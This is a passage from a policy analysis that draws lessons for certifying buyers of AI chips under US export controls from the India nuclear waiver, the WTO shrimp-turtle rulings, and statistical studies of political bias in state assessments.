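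Consensus also made the exemption hard to undo. After 6 September, any single state could use the veto that had protected the 1992 rule to keep India's exemption from it in place. An expiry date would have avoided this, because India's supporters would have needed everyone's agreement to renew the exemption. The ozone treaty's members had exempted Poland and Turkey for only a year at a time. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2008), the suppliers were rumoured to have considered periodic reviews of India's compliance. They settled for telling each other at their annual meetings which exports they had approved.

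### The inspector and the deciding body

The IAEA inspects, the suppliers' group sets the conditions for exports, and each government licenses its own exports. Belfield proposes a similar split for chips. In India's case, though, nobody made a technical finding on whether India met the conditions as a whole. The IAEA's board had approved an agreement under which inspections could start, but that is different from finding that a state complies. Assessing India's export controls was not the agency's job, and the suppliers' group had no staff of its own to do it. The group's members recorded only that they had "taken note" of what India was doing.

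The safeguards agreement came into force on 11 May 2009, eight months after the waiver. Suppliers could not legally ship anything under the waiver before then, so the early decision put no material at risk. But it did allow politicians to say that steps were complete before they were. On 10 September 2008 Bush certified to Congress that India had filed its declaration of civil plants with the IAEA. Eight days later an IAEA spokesperson said that India had "not yet" done so. Congress avoided the problem by requiring only that the eventual list of plants be broadly consistent with a plan the Indian government had shown its parliament in 2006.

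The IAEA's findings since then have been favourable but narrow. For 2024, it concluded that the nuclear material and plants under safeguards in India, Israel and Pakistan had remained in peaceful use, but it could not draw a conclusion about plants in those countries that it doesn't inspect.

Suppliers also see little of the evidence behind these findings. Under India's agreement, the IAEA may give specific information about its inspections only to its board and to staff who need it. It needs the consent of the board and of the states concerned to publish more than a summary list of what it safeguards. A supplier without a seat on the board has to take the findings on trust. A chip certifier that relied on another body's inspectors should have the right to read their reports before it decides.

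### More inspections or a weaker rule

Rice called the waiver a big step forward for non-proliferation, and the rise in the number of inspected reactors is evidence for her view. In 16 years, the 1992 rule had not led India to open its plants. Six Indian power reactors were under safeguards in 2008. By April 2026 there were 16, according to Business Standard's *Australia to Uzbekistan* (2026). Some of these are new, but India might well have built them outside safeguards if it had still been cut off from foreign fuel.

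The opposing case is that inspectors gained access to the plants that mattered least. India could make weapons material at its military sites, so it had little reason to divert material from a civil reactor under IAEA inspection. It could also burn imported uranium in its civil reactors and keep more of its own for bombs, as critics in the US Congress feared. India imported about 18,840 tonnes of uranium between 2008–09 and 2024–25, ten times what it needed for 2025. How much Indian uranium these imports freed for the military is not public.

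Inspecting every imported chip would not solve the equivalent problem, because a state could run its civil data centres on those chips and reserve its own uninspected chips for the army.

Other states had given up the right to nuclear weapons and accepted inspections of all their nuclear sites, partly in return for access to nuclear technology. India now had most of that access and kept its weapons. After the meeting, one diplomat commented, "NPT RIP?" The treaty is still in force, but the waiver showed other states outside it that the suppliers' main condition was negotiable for a country that was important enough. The harm from this probably outweighed the benefit of the extra inspections.

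### Supplies, Pakistan and the membership bid

The waiver allowed members to sell to India but did not oblige them to. India later signed cooperation agreements with about a dozen countries, according to ThePrint. France and Russia had theirs nearly ready when the group approved the waiver. Australia, which had previously allowed uranium sales only to members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, signed an agreement with India in 2014, but large-scale exports did not follow. The two governments completed the arrangements for those exports only in July 2026, according to ETV Bharat's *Uranium From Australia Will Boost India's Nuclear Energy Plans* (2026).

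In 2011 the group met one of the 2008 objectors' demands by tightening its guidelines to make treaty membership a condition for enrichment and reprocessing exports. Indian newspapers and opposition parties called this a reversal of the waiver, according to World Politics Review's *NSG’s India Waiver Highlights Flawed U.S. Approach*. The change should not have been a complete surprise, because the expectation of a general rule like this had helped American diplomats in 2008 talk other members out of a ban aimed at India.

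China didn't seek an exemption for Pakistan, which is also outside the treaty and keeps its weapons plants closed to inspectors. Before joining the group in 2004, China had built one power reactor at Chashma in Pakistan and agreed to build a second. It later argued that its earlier commitments also covered two more, which started up in 2016 and 2017. China has since built two larger reactors near Karachi and begun a fifth at Chashma. The IAEA safeguards the completed reactors, but the 1992 rule requires safeguards on all of the recipient country's nuclear activities. According to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, Chinese regulations contain the same requirement.

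The United States objected to the sales, but the group could not act against China without China's consent. The group says it has no mechanism for limiting supply. China's nuclear cooperation with Pakistan long predated the waiver, so the waiver did not cause the sales, but it made American complaints about them less convincing.

India applied to join the group in 2016. As a member, it could help write the guidelines and veto any attempt to withdraw its exemption. At that year's meeting in Seoul, China and several other members opposed the application because India had not signed the treaty, NDTV reported. Treaty membership is only one of the factors members should consider, and states outside the treaty took part in the group's meetings in the 1970s, but every existing member must agree to admit a new one.

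According to CAPSS (2026), an Indian defence think tank, China wants criteria for all states outside the treaty and links India's application to Pakistan's. This suits China, which is close to Pakistan, but the request is reasonable because the group exempted India in 2008 without setting criteria that other states could try to meet.

The application was still pending in February 2026 (EurAsian Times, 2026). Slovakia promised a "constructive approach" to it that June (The Tribune, *Slovakia reaffirms constructive approach for India's Nuclear Suppliers Group membership*), and Australia repeated its support in July, but neither statement helps much while China objects.

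### Consent under pressure

Every member had a formal veto, and the group published the waiver, so the decision has a better claim to legitimacy than one government's announcement. The pressure on the objectors and the choice of who took part weaken that claim. Pakistan had an obvious interest in India's nuclear trade but no seat in the group. Most members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty had no seat either, although they had endorsed the rule that the suppliers were setting aside. India was not a member, but it approved the drafts as they were written, which gave it far more influence than any applicant had under the ozone treaty.

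The group adopted the waiver 31 days after receiving the American draft, far less time than the ozone treaty's members needed in 1992–93. The comparison slightly overstates the group's speed, because the United States and India had spent three years preparing the case. The rush at the end also suited the United States, since Congress was due to sit only until 26 September and Bush had a few months left in office. China reportedly wanted a third round of talks, which might have given the smaller states time to organise.

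Israel and Pakistan are the closest comparisons for judging political bias. Like India, they were outside the treaty and allowed inspections only at particular plants, but neither received an exemption. The group had a good reason to treat Pakistan differently, because Abdul Qadeer Khan, a leader of Pakistan's enrichment programme, had sold enrichment technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. Israel had no such scandal, but it had less need of an exemption because it had no nuclear power stations to fuel. The group might have been able to defend its choice of India, but it never published a comparison of the three countries.

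The veto failed to prevent favouritism because small members had reason to fear using it. Ireland or New Zealand could have stopped the waiver alone, but would then have had to face both the United States and India. China has blocked India's membership of the Nuclear Suppliers Group for a decade because it can withstand the pressure. A consensus rule therefore favours powerful members, since small ones may not dare to use their veto. A secret ballot would protect small members better, but it would also make it harder to hold them to account.

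India gave the United States things unrelated to India's own compliance. In January 2006 the US ambassador in Delhi, David Mulford, warned that the deal would fail in Congress if India did not vote against Iran at the IAEA. India did so the following month. In September 2008 William Burns, a senior State Department official, told senators that India intended to buy at least 10,000 megawatts of American reactors. The waiver mentions neither the vote nor the planned purchase. Lewis also wondered what the United States had traded for China's cooperation, but he had no evidence of a deal.

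American companies did not get the reactor business they had hoped for. According to ETV Bharat's *Strong Supply Chains, Talent Make India Perfect Partner For US* (2026), a liability law that India passed in 2010 kept foreign companies away because it set tough penalties for suppliers of nuclear equipment. India has only recently eased the law. Russia and the uranium exporters made most of the sales, although the United States had done most of the diplomatic work for the exemption.

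## US shrimp import certification and the limits a trade tribunal set

Pakistan objected to India's nuclear waiver but could not challenge it in court, because the suppliers' guidelines are not legally binding. Shrimp exporters could take their dispute to the World Trade Organization (WTO). In October 1996 India, Malaysia, Pakistan and Thailand complained there about how the United States certified countries to sell it shrimp. The WTO's judges accepted that one state may certify others, but they found many faults in how the United States did it.

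### Section 609

Sea turtles that swim into a shrimp trawler's net usually drown. A turtle excluder device (TED) is a grid in the net that lets shrimp through and guides turtles out of an opening. The United States issued rules in 1987 requiring its own trawlers to use TEDs, and Congress extended the policy to imports in 1989.

Section 609 of Public Law 101-162 bans imports of shrimp caught with technology that may harm sea turtles, unless the president certifies the country that caught it. Presidents have delegated certification to the State Department. The statute, reproduced in OMB.report's *Section 609 Legal Authorities*, gives countries two ways to qualify. A country can show that its turtle protection rules, and the rate at which its boats catch turtles, are comparable to those of the United States. Or it can show that its shrimp fishing poses no threat to turtles, for example because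 its waters are too cold for them.

At first the State Department applied the ban to only fourteen countries around the Caribbean and the western Atlantic, and gave them three years to adopt TEDs. The Earth Island Institute, an environmental group, sued. On 29 December 1995 the US Court of International Trade ordered the department to extend the ban worldwide by 1 May 1996, and later refused to postpone the deadline. The department published its new guidelines twelve days before the deadline.

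### The ruling of 1998

The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the WTO's main treaty on goods, forbids most import bans. Article XX makes exceptions for certain purposes, including conserving natural resources that can run out. A government that relies on one of these exceptions must not discriminate arbitrarily or unjustifiably between countries where the same conditions prevail.

A panel, the WTO's equivalent of a trial court, ruled against the United States in May 1998. It held that import bans of this kind threatened the multilateral trading system whatever their purpose. The Appellate Body rejected that reasoning on appeal in October. It accepted that Section 609 served a legitimate conservation aim and that governments relying on Article XX will often make market access depend on policies they have set unilaterally. It reasoned that if this were enough to defeat the defence,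 most of the article's exceptions would be useless.

The United States still lost, because of how it applied the law. The WTO Appellate Body's report, *United States* (1998), found four main faults.

The tribunal's first objection was to the rigidity of certification. The statute asks for a "comparable" programme, but in practice US officials checked only whether a country required turtle excluder devices (TEDs) or fell within one of the narrow exceptions allowed to American boats. They ignored other ways of protecting turtles. During the case, they also kept out shrimp caught with TEDs if it came from an uncertified country. The judges found this hard to reconcile with the aim of saving turtles, since the boats were using the same method as American ones. They suspected that the United States cared more about getting other governments to copy its rules.

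The second was unequal diplomacy. Section 609 requires the Secretary of State to negotiate agreements to protect sea turtles as soon as possible. The United States negotiated a convention with its neighbours in the Americas, but it did not propose talks to the four complainants until after the ban took effect. Even then, it only exchanged documents with them.

The third fault was unequal preparation. The fourteen original countries had three years to adjust, while everyone else had four months and much less help with the technology. The United States argued that later adopters needed less time because TEDs had improved. The judges replied that governments still had to pass laws, pay for enforcement and fit the devices to hundreds or thousands of boats. India said it had about 47,000 mechanised nets. The State Department also could not blame the court that had set the deadline, because a state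 is responsible for its courts as well as its ministries.

The last fault was the procedure, which the Appellate Body called "singularly informal and casual". Applicants had no formal chance to be heard or to answer arguments against them. The department gave no written reasons, provided no appeal and didn't tell governments that it had refused them. Australia, Pakistan and Tunisia had to infer their refusals from their absence from a published list.

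### The revision, and why it survived

The State Department kept the import ban and rewrote the guidelines in July 1999. A country could now qualify without turtle excluder devices (TEDs) if it proved that its own programme was equally effective. The department added that it knew of no other measure as effective as TEDs for standard trawl nets, so this route may have been harder to use than it looked. But it did agree not to judge every alternative on numbers alone. When one commenter asked it to require 97 per cent effectiveness, the share of turtles that a properly fitted TED releases, the department answered that such a figure might not suit a country that closed its fishing grounds when turtles were present.

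The new procedure follows a calendar:

- A government applies by 1 September, and American officials then try to visit. Each visit ends with a meeting about any problems they found.
- By 15 March the department writes to any government that seems likely to fail, giving its reasons and suggesting what to fix.
- The government has until 15 April to send more evidence and can ask for a meeting.
- By 1 May the department decides. A refusal must again come with reasons and the steps needed to pass.
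- A refused government can ask for reconsideration at any time. If a new visit confirms that it has fixed the problem, the department certifies it immediately.

Malaysia challenged the revised system, arguing that the United States had to conclude an international agreement before it could ban shrimp imports. The Appellate Body disagreed in October 2001, because such a requirement would give every negotiating partner a veto over American policy. The United States only had to make efforts to negotiate comparable to those it had made in the Americas. It had done so by circulating a draft outline, taking part in meetings in Malaysia and Australia, and helping pay for negotiations on an agreement for the Indian Ocean and South-East Asia.

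Malaysia warned that a government could now offer talks on its own standards, let the talks fail and then impose the standards anyway. The test does have this weakness, but the judges limited it somewhat by upholding the ban only as long as serious, good-faith efforts to reach an agreement continued.

The WTO's judges also held that requiring a programme "comparable in effectiveness" left exporters enough freedom. Malaysia complained that the guidelines did not mention its circumstances, since its boats catch shrimp mostly by accident while trawling for fish. But Malaysia had never applied for certification, so the judges had no decision to review. They said that guidelines must be flexible enough to allow for such differences but need not list them country by country. WTO members adopted the ruling on 21 November 2001, according to the WTO's *United States* (2001).

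The litigation lasted five years. The complainants waited two years for the 1998 ruling, and the United States then had thirteen months to comply. The import ban stayed in force throughout, and WTO rulings do not normally compensate exporters for sales already lost. A buyer refused chips that become outdated within a few years would gain almost nothing from winning on this timetable.

### The list in 2026

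Section 609 is still in force, and the State Department still cites the 1999 guidelines. In its latest notice, in the Federal Register (2026), the department certifies 36 countries and Hong Kong. Twelve qualify because their programmes are comparable to the American one, sixteen because they fish only in cold water, and the other eight and Hong Kong because their small boats or fishing methods do not endanger turtles. The Southern Shrimp Alliance's *State Department Makes No Changes to Section 609 Certifications in 2026* (2026) counts 42 countries, apparently because it includes six where only particular fisheries qualify.

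None of the four complainants is on the list. They won better treatment for applicants, but not certification. They can still export farmed shrimp, which Section 609 does not restrict.

The department refused to certify Australia in the 1990s without telling it. Australia is still uncertified as a country, but shrimp from four of its fisheries can now enter. For the three that rely on TEDs, the department first had to find that the Australian government properly monitors TED use. An Australian official must also sign the form that goes with each shipment.

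Environmental groups opposed this kind of exception in 1999 on two grounds. A turtle that escapes from one boat can drown in the next boat's net, and a government has less reason to regulate its whole fleet if its best boats can already export. The first objection is weaker for chips, because a server in a well-guarded data centre does not move to a badly guarded one by itself, but the second applies just as much.

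The list also offers some evidence on whether certification is politically biased. Russia is certified because its waters are cold, even though the United States has banned Russian seafood since 2022 for other reasons. The department evidently kept its finding about turtles separate from the dispute over Ukraine. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Shrimp Imports from Mexico Restricted* reports that the department also suspended the certification of Mexico, a close trading partner, which has since regained it. China and Venezuela lost their certifications in May 2020, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Shrimp Imports from China and Venezuela Restricted* (2020), and are still off the list. Their bad relations with Washington at the time are not in themselves evidence of bias, since Russia is certified.

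Being impartial is easier when little money is involved. The industry group values US imports of wild-caught shrimp in 2025 at $325.8 million, much less than the 35,000 chips that Commerce approved for G42 would cost.

### The checklist, applied to chips

The rulings and the revised guidelines provide a checklist for any state that certifies other states on its own. The right-hand column applies each item to chips.

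| From the shrimp case | For a state certifying chip buyers alone |
|---|---|
| Accept a different programme that works as well | Accept any safeguards that keep chips with authorised users, even if they differ from its own |
| Consider local conditions | Distinguish a busy transit port from a country with three large data centres |
| Do not exclude goods produced in the approved way just because of where they come from | Let a secure data centre qualify even if its country does not |
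| Negotiate with comparable effort | Offer similar countries equally serious talks |
| Allow comparable time and give comparable help | Give similar countries the same notice, training and tracking tools |
| Publish the steps and dates | Say when it will decide and what evidence it needs |
| Give provisional reasons and hear the reply | Send the government a summary of the case against it before the decision becomes final |
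| Give final reasons and a way to pass | Name the failures and what would correct them |
| Provide a review | Let someone other than the original decision-maker reconsider |

BIS would do poorly on the first half of this list. Its licence exemption for American-owned operators in Malaysia resembles the old refusal of TED-caught shrimp from uncertified countries, because it depends on who owns a facility rather than what happens inside it. Malaysia can at least apply for licences case by case, which shrimp exporters in uncertified countries could not do in 1996.

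Washington negotiated a framework with the UAE in May 2025 and may have offered Malaysia and Thailand something similar in private. If it did not, it has repeated the mistake it made with the turtle convention. The five countries had only four days in November 2026, far less than the four months that the Appellate Body found too short.

Country listings by BIS fall furthest short on the second half, which covers procedure, because a listed government has no right to a hearing, reasons specific to its case, or an appeal. BIS could copy most of the State Department's calendar without weakening its controls, though three items would need some adjustment.

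Advance warning is riskier for chips than for shrimp. If a government learns in March that it may lose access in May, it could tell its companies, and smugglers could spend the weeks between buying chips. A certifier could avoid this by suspending licence-free shipments first and hearing the government within a month or two. The risk of such buying can justify acting without warning, but the certifier should still explain its decision to the government afterwards.

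Equal effectiveness is also harder to measure for chips. Scientists can count the turtles that a fleet catches over a whole fishing season, the minimum the guidelines require for such a study. Nobody publishes a comparable diversion rate for chips. The State Department offers to comment on the design of a country's study before the country relies on it. BIS could likewise comment on the design of an audit that located a random sample of servers every few months.

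The State Department never fully met the last item. A refused country can ask for reconsideration, but the same department decides again. The Appellate Body criticised the lack of an appeal in 1998, but Malaysia did not raise the point when it appealed in 2001. A chip certifier should do better, because it will more often rely on secret evidence that the applicant cannot test. A few security-cleared reviewers from outside the office that made the decision could read the file on the applicant's behalf.

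### Why the same challenge might fail for chips

Malaysia and Thailand, two of the countries that challenged the shrimp rules, are now among the five that BIS has put under a licence requirement. They could complain to the WTO again, but would probably gain less this time.

GATT's ban on trade restrictions covers exports as well as imports, and so does its rule that a member must give all other members the best treatment it gives any country. A government could argue that BIS breaks the second rule by letting chips go freely to one country but requiring a licence for another. However, winning such a case would be less useful to a chip buyer than to a shrimp exporter. The exporter regains a market, but the buyer still needs the other side to sell, and the WTO's usual sanction, permission to raise tariffs on the loser's goods, would not supply the chips.

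China has already challenged American chip controls at the WTO. Kanth (2022) reports in *China initiates dispute at WTO over US sanctions in CHIPS Act* that China began the dispute on 12 December 2022, arguing that the United States was stretching the idea of national security too far. The Office of the US Trade Representative (USTR) lists the case as pending in *Measures on Certain Semiconductor and other Products, and Related Services and Technologies*. The rules China says the United States broke include those requiring equal treatment and the publication of trade regulations. Taiwan asked to join the first talks, citing its industry's 26 per cent share of global semiconductor revenue in 2021. It could ask because the WTO, unlike the ozone treaty, admits customs territories as well as states.

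The main obstacle is that for chips the United States would rely on Article XXI, the security exception, rather than Article XX, which it relied on in the shrimp case. Nearly everything on the checklist comes from the conditions attached to Article XX, and Article XXI has no clause against discrimination. Article XXI lets a member take any action "which it considers necessary for the protection of its essential security interests" if the action concerns nuclear materials, concerns trade in arms or in other goods that directly or indirectly supply a military, or is taken in time of war or "other emergency in international relations".

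Governments long disagreed about whether a panel could review such a claim. The first panel to decide, in April 2019, considered Russia's restrictions on Ukrainian goods crossing Russian territory. It held that a panel must judge for itself whether one of the three situations exists. If one does, the government has wide discretion, but it must define its security interests in good faith, and its measure must have a plausible connection to them. Russia won because its conflict with Ukraine was clearly an emergency.

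Later panels used much the same approach, and some governments lost. In 2020 a panel accepted that Saudi Arabia's break with Qatar was an emergency, but saw no plausible link between that emergency and Saudi Arabia's failure to prosecute pirates of Qatari television. In December 2022 panels rejected the American security defence of tariffs on steel and aluminium. Another panel rejected the American security defence of a rule that goods from Hong Kong must be labelled "China", because relations, though tense, were not bad enough to count as an emergency.

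The United States reads "which it considers" as covering the whole provision. On this reading, each government decides whether its security requires a measure, and a panel can only record that the government has invoked the exception. In its reply to Taiwan, USTR reserved the position that national security is not for the WTO to review. The wording gives this reading some support, but it would let a government escape any trade obligation just by invoking security.

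Under the panels' reading, the United States has a stronger case for chips than it had for steel. Advanced chips have military uses, and BIS could plausibly say it is keeping them from the Chinese armed forces. That argument is harder to make about a civilian data centre in Malaysia, a country with which the United States has no emergency. BIS would have to persuade a panel that such centres indirectly supply China's military, or that US relations with China amount to an emergency that reaches Malaysia. The US government's 25 per cent share of chip sales to China would not help, because a panel could reasonably ask why a danger to essential security becomes acceptable once the government is paid. Malaysia might well win before a panel, even if China lost.

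A government that loses a WTO case can block the ruling by appealing it. An appeal needs three Appellate Body members, and because the United States has blocked appointments, the body has been unable to hear new appeals since December 2019. WTO members cannot adopt a panel report while an appeal is pending, so the ruling never takes effect. The United States appealed the steel and Hong Kong rulings in this way in January 2023. It did so again in early 2026 after losing a case about clean-energy tax credits, according to the WTO's *Panel to review Indian measures on batteries, e-vehicles* (2026).

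There is little sign that the WTO's Appellate Body will be restored. The United States blocked the selection of new members for the hundredth time in September 2026, according to Law360's *US Blocks WTO Appellate Body Selection For 100th Time*. The proposal to fill the seats has the support of 130 WTO members, but the United States says it does nothing to address American concerns about how the system works, according to the WTO's *Panel to review Indian measures on solar, IT goods*. Some WTO members have agreed to use arbitration for appeals among themselves, but the United States has not joined them.

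Governments still bring WTO cases against the United States. On 24 November 2026, nine days after BIS announced its list of five, WTO members considered Brazil's request for a panel on American tariffs, according to the WTO's *Brazil requests dispute panel regarding additional duties imposed by the United States* (2026). Brazil could also request a panel on chips. The panel's report would put an independent opinion on record even if it never took effect, and it might embarrass Washington into explaining the listing. But Article XXI also lets a government withhold any information whose disclosure it considers contrary to its essential security interests, so the United States could fight the case without showing Brazil the evidence behind the listing.

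## Measured favouritism in national and international assessments

Most certifications have more than one plausible explanation. The Emirati upgrade may have rewarded good export controls or a large investment, and some supporters of India's nuclear waiver sincerely expected it to lead to more inspections. People can therefore select cases to support either the view that certifiers play favourites or the view that they can be trusted.

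Statistical studies avoid some of this difficulty by checking, across hundreds or thousands of decisions, whether a state is treated more favourably when it becomes more useful to whoever is judging it. The studies below cover human rights, trafficking, aid, loans and ordinary trade. Their numbers don't transfer directly to chips, but they give a fair idea of where favouritism enters the process.

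### The State Department and its Cold War allies

The US State Department publishes yearly reports on human rights in other countries. Qian and Yanagizawa-Drott (2009), in *The Strategic Determinants of U.S. Human Rights Reporting*, examined whether these reports favoured American allies during the Cold War. They measured bias as the difference between the State Department's reports and Amnesty International's reports on the same countries, because a favourable report on an ally could reflect better treatment of its people.

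Amnesty may have been stricter than the State Department about every country, so the researchers also compared allies with other countries, during and after the Cold War. If the State Department rated allies one point better than Amnesty did during the Cold War but only half a point better afterwards, while the gap for other countries stayed the same, the half-point drop would count as favouritism towards allies.

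Researchers found that an alliance with the United States improved a country's State Department report relative to Amnesty's, and that the effect was statistically significant. Chance is therefore an unlikely explanation, but the effect could still be small, so the result is better evidence that bias existed than of how much there was.

The main weakness is the use of Amnesty's reports as the benchmark. Amnesty is a campaigning organisation, and it may have been most critical of governments that Washington could influence. If it became less critical of them after the Cold War, the figures would look much as if the State Department had stopped favouring them. A follow-up by Qian and Yanagizawa-Drott, *Government Distortion in Independently Owned Media*, partly addresses this by examining how an ally's treatment changed with membership of the UN Security Council, when its goodwill mattered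 more. The State Department under-reported abuses by strategic allies while they were on the council, and a general change of attitude at Amnesty cannot easily explain a pattern that depends on membership.

Six national American newspapers also covered those allies' abuses less. Press scrutiny is therefore a weaker check on a biased certifier than it seems, at least when the press gets much of its information from the certifier's government.

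### Trafficking rankings, the nearest thing to a chip list

The State Department's annual *Trafficking in Persons Report* ranks governments by how well they respond to human trafficking. It has more serious automatic consequences than a human rights report, which has few. The United States must withhold non-humanitarian aid, including military aid, from countries in the lowest tier and oppose loans to them at the World Bank and the International Monetary Fund (IMF), which lends to governments in financial trouble.

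*Understanding the Adoption, Prioritization, and Biases Within Anti-Human Trafficking Policy* (Harmon, 2023) describes how the department produces the report. Trafficking specialists write a narrative about each country and recommend a rank. Senior diplomats and political appointees can then change the rank, out of public view. A 2015 Reuters investigation found that the diplomats often prevailed in disputes over ranks, but found no sign that anyone had rewritten the narratives.

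This division of labour makes bias testable. In *TIP for Tat* (2020), Rachel Harmon, Daniel Arnon and Baekkwan Park tested whether officials gave similar narratives similar ranks. They trained an algorithm on the reports to learn which kinds of narrative went with which rank, then checked whether that relationship held over time. It should stay stable if officials rank by the facts in the narrative.

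Worldwide, they saw little sign that standards had changed. In Asia, the relationship shifted sharply around the start of negotiations for the Trans-Pacific Partnership, a trade agreement between the United States and eleven other countries, and not before. Malaysia was one of those countries. Mark Lagon, a former head of the trafficking office, later told a House subcommittee that Malaysia's 2015 upgrade was unjustified and seemed to have more to do with the trade agreement than with merit.

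The evidence for political bias comes from one region in one period, when other parts of American policy towards Asia were also changing. The test shows a break in the pattern but doesn't measure how many countries were ranked wrongly, and it cannot detect bias in the narratives. Human Trafficking Search's *TIP-ping the Scales* describes the research on the trafficking rankings as narrow, but interprets most of it as supporting the charge of political influence. It also reports a simpler complaint, that the United States keeps putting itself in the top tier while its prosecutions and protection of victims decline.

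Of the assessments measured here, these rankings most resemble a BIS country list. One government judges others, officials with wider diplomatic aims make the final choice, and penalties follow. Outsiders could detect the bias only because the State Department publishes its specialists' account of each country alongside its rank. BIS published no such account of Indonesia or Brazil, so nobody can run the same test on its list of five countries.

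### Aid to temporary members of the Security Council

Collective bodies are harder to study because it is rarely clear which states they have a reason to favour. The UN Security Council makes some of these states easier to identify, because larger countries want the votes of small states while they are members. Ten of its fifteen seats rotate among states elected for two years, and a state cannot serve two terms in a row. A resolution needs nine votes, so even when the five permanent members agree, at least four of the others must join them.

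Kuziemko and Werker (2006), in *How Much Is a Seat on the Security Council Worth*, asked whether developing countries receive more aid while serving on the UN Security Council. Using figures for American aid from 1946 to 2001 and UN development aid from 1960 to 2001, they compared each country's aid during its term with its aid in other years, allowing for worldwide and regional trends. They also sorted the years by how many *New York Times* articles mentioned the council, as a rough measure of how much a vote mattered.

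| Aid to a council member | Estimated increase | 95 per cent range |
|---|---|---|
| From the United States, average year | 59% | 0 to 154% |
| From the United States, important year | about 170% | 14 to 537% |
| From the UN, average year | 8% | −9 to 28% |
| From the UN, important year | 53% | 11 to 110% |

The ranges, which follow from the study's standard errors, are very wide. The average American increase falls just short of statistical significance, and the average UN increase could easily be zero. The results for important years are firmer, while in quiet years a seat brought essentially no increase.

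The timing of the aid counts against two innocent explanations, that a seat might draw attention to a country's needs or that a country growing in influence might win both a seat and more aid. Aid was no higher in the year before a country's election, rose around the time it was elected and served, and returned roughly to its old level within two years of its leaving. Better awareness of its needs should have lasted longer. Countries also campaign for seats years ahead, so they could hardly have timed their terms to coincide with a crisis. Kuziemko and Werker also cite a reanalysis by Tamura and Kunieda that used different methods and reached the same conclusions.

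The size of the effect is much less certain than its direction. The calculation uses logarithms, and zero has no logarithm, so Kuziemko and Werker entered $1 for a country that received no aid. A first grant of $13,000 then counts as a 13,000-fold increase. When they exclude the years without aid, the estimated increase in American aid in important years falls from about 170 to about 40 per cent. Aid in quiet years also falls by about 41 per cent, which vote-buying doesn't explain. They call the results robust, and the direction of the effect in important years is robust, but the 59 per cent figure is imprecise.

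They also could not show that the money changed any votes, since nobody knows how a country would have voted without it. Threats may matter as well as rewards. The United States cut Yemen's aid after Yemen refused to support the use of force against Iraq.

The UN increase came mainly from one agency. In important years, council members received 63 per cent more from UNICEF, the UN children's fund, which had only American directors from 1947 to the time of the study. None of the other four large agencies showed a clear increase, but this doesn't prove they were impartial. The estimate for the UN refugee agency is compatible with anything from a 42 per cent fall to a tripling. UNICEF's extra money may also have come from the United States, because donors can earmark their contributions for particular projects.

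### Softer loan conditions at the IMF

IMF loans resemble certification more than aid does, because the IMF pays in instalments and expects the borrower to meet conditions along the way. Its largest shareholders also have the most votes, so a few governments can influence what its international staff recommends.

In *Global Horse Trading*, Dreher, Sturm and Vreeland (2008) studied 197 countries from 1951 to 2004. They found that temporary members of the UN Security Council were more likely to be in IMF programmes, even after accounting for economic and political differences and fixed features of each country. They also found some evidence that these members' loans had fewer conditions.

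*Politics and IMF Conditionality* (2015) uses data on up to 314 loan arrangements with 101 countries between 1992 and 2008. Dreher and colleagues estimate that temporary members of the UN Security Council received about 30 per cent fewer loan conditions, though this figure should be treated as rough because the abstract gives no margin of error. They suggest that the IMF's major shareholders traded softer terms for influence on the council.

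Their own earlier result is a reason for caution. If a council seat makes it easier to get a loan, some members will have borrowed when their economies were in fairly good shape, and a healthier borrower may need fewer conditions. Counting conditions also treats a trivial reporting duty and a painful budget cut as equal. Both problems cast more doubt on the size of the estimate than on the general suspicion of favouritism, since easier access to loans would itself be a favour.

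The favour took the form of a lower standard, which is worrying for a chip treaty. An outside reader would see a normal IMF programme, with conditions and reviews, and would notice what was missing only by comparing it with many others. A powerful government may prefer to grant a favour this way, because the institution's name makes it look less like one.

### When trade rules take leverage away

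These studies measure how political importance changes a judgement. A separate question is whether rules can stop a government from using access to its goods to get unrelated concessions. The political scientist Allison Carnegie has studied this in the case of the WTO, whose members promise not to change trade terms at will.

*States Held Hostage* (Carnegie 2014) starts with what economists call a hold-up problem. Suppose a country builds a data centre that will need American chips for a decade. Once the country has spent the money, the US government can threaten to cut off the chips unless it votes a certain way at the UN. A government that expects this may build a smaller data centre or none, even though the project would have benefited both sides. A rule that credibly protects the chip supply removes this reason to underinvest.

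If that is right, WTO membership should help most where two countries have political reasons to distrust each other. Carnegie found that membership did increase trade most between states that differed in power, type of government and alliances. It also increased fixed investment and trade in goods that depend heavily on contracts, where hold-up should do the most harm.

In *Instruments of Coercion* (2013), Carnegie argues that aid donors who could no longer use trade to apply pressure turned to other levers. Her later book, *Power Plays* (2015), compares states before and after they joined the WTO and finds that trade flows became less closely tied to political tensions, while other means of influence became more closely tied to them. However, she concludes in the chapter *Reduced Effectiveness of Coercion* that these substitutes were incomplete, and that members lost some of their power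 to influence their partners' human rights records. Some uses of leverage are therefore worth having, and a rule against trading would remove those too.

The main difficulty with this work is that states do not join the WTO at random. A government often joins while it is opening its economy and repairing its foreign relations, and either could weaken the link between trade and politics without WTO membership. Trade figures also do not capture threats that succeeded without being carried out. The findings are good evidence that membership weakens the link, but they do not establish how much leverage a similar rule would remove from the chip trade.

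Carnegie's evidence concerns trade policy in general, whereas chip leverage comes from withholding exports. *International Power* (2025) models that case. In its model, countries plan their imports before disputes arise. The exporter can then threaten to cut supply, and the buyer is vulnerable because it cannot quickly change its plans and switch suppliers. A buyer with a half-built data centre is in much the same position.

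The current US administration is open about its interest in this kind of bargaining. The Carnegie Endowment wrote in June 2026 that it uses leverage, notably on trade, to extract concessions in bilateral deals. WTO rules do little to restrain it on chips, because they contain a security exception and the WTO has no working appeals court. Carnegie's work suggests that if a new agreement forbade trading chips for investment, some of the bargaining would move to tariffs, aid or arms sales. That would still be an improvement, because decisions about chips would depend more on security.

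### What seems to reduce bias

This evidence suggests that collective bodies do not remove political bias. They probably dilute it when no single member dominates, but pass on a dominant member's preferences. Kuziemko and Werker sensibly explain the smaller UN figures by noting that Washington can give its own aid alone but needs officials from many countries to cooperate before the UN gives any. However, the ranges for American and UN aid overlap so much that the difference could be partly chance.

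Published criteria help mainly when the certifier has to apply them in writing, because readers can then see a mismatch. The trafficking report has stated criteria for each tier, but in 2016 the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, raised concerns that some narratives seemed to contradict them. Most narratives also did not explain why a country had changed tier.

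The evidence better supports keeping specialists separate from the officials who decide. In the trafficking report, most complaints were about the ranks, and far fewer were about the narratives. Specialists can also be biased, and the IMF's professional staff did not prevent council members from getting softer terms. So independent staff seem to protect the technical finding better than the subsequent decision, and to protect it best when they publish it themselves.

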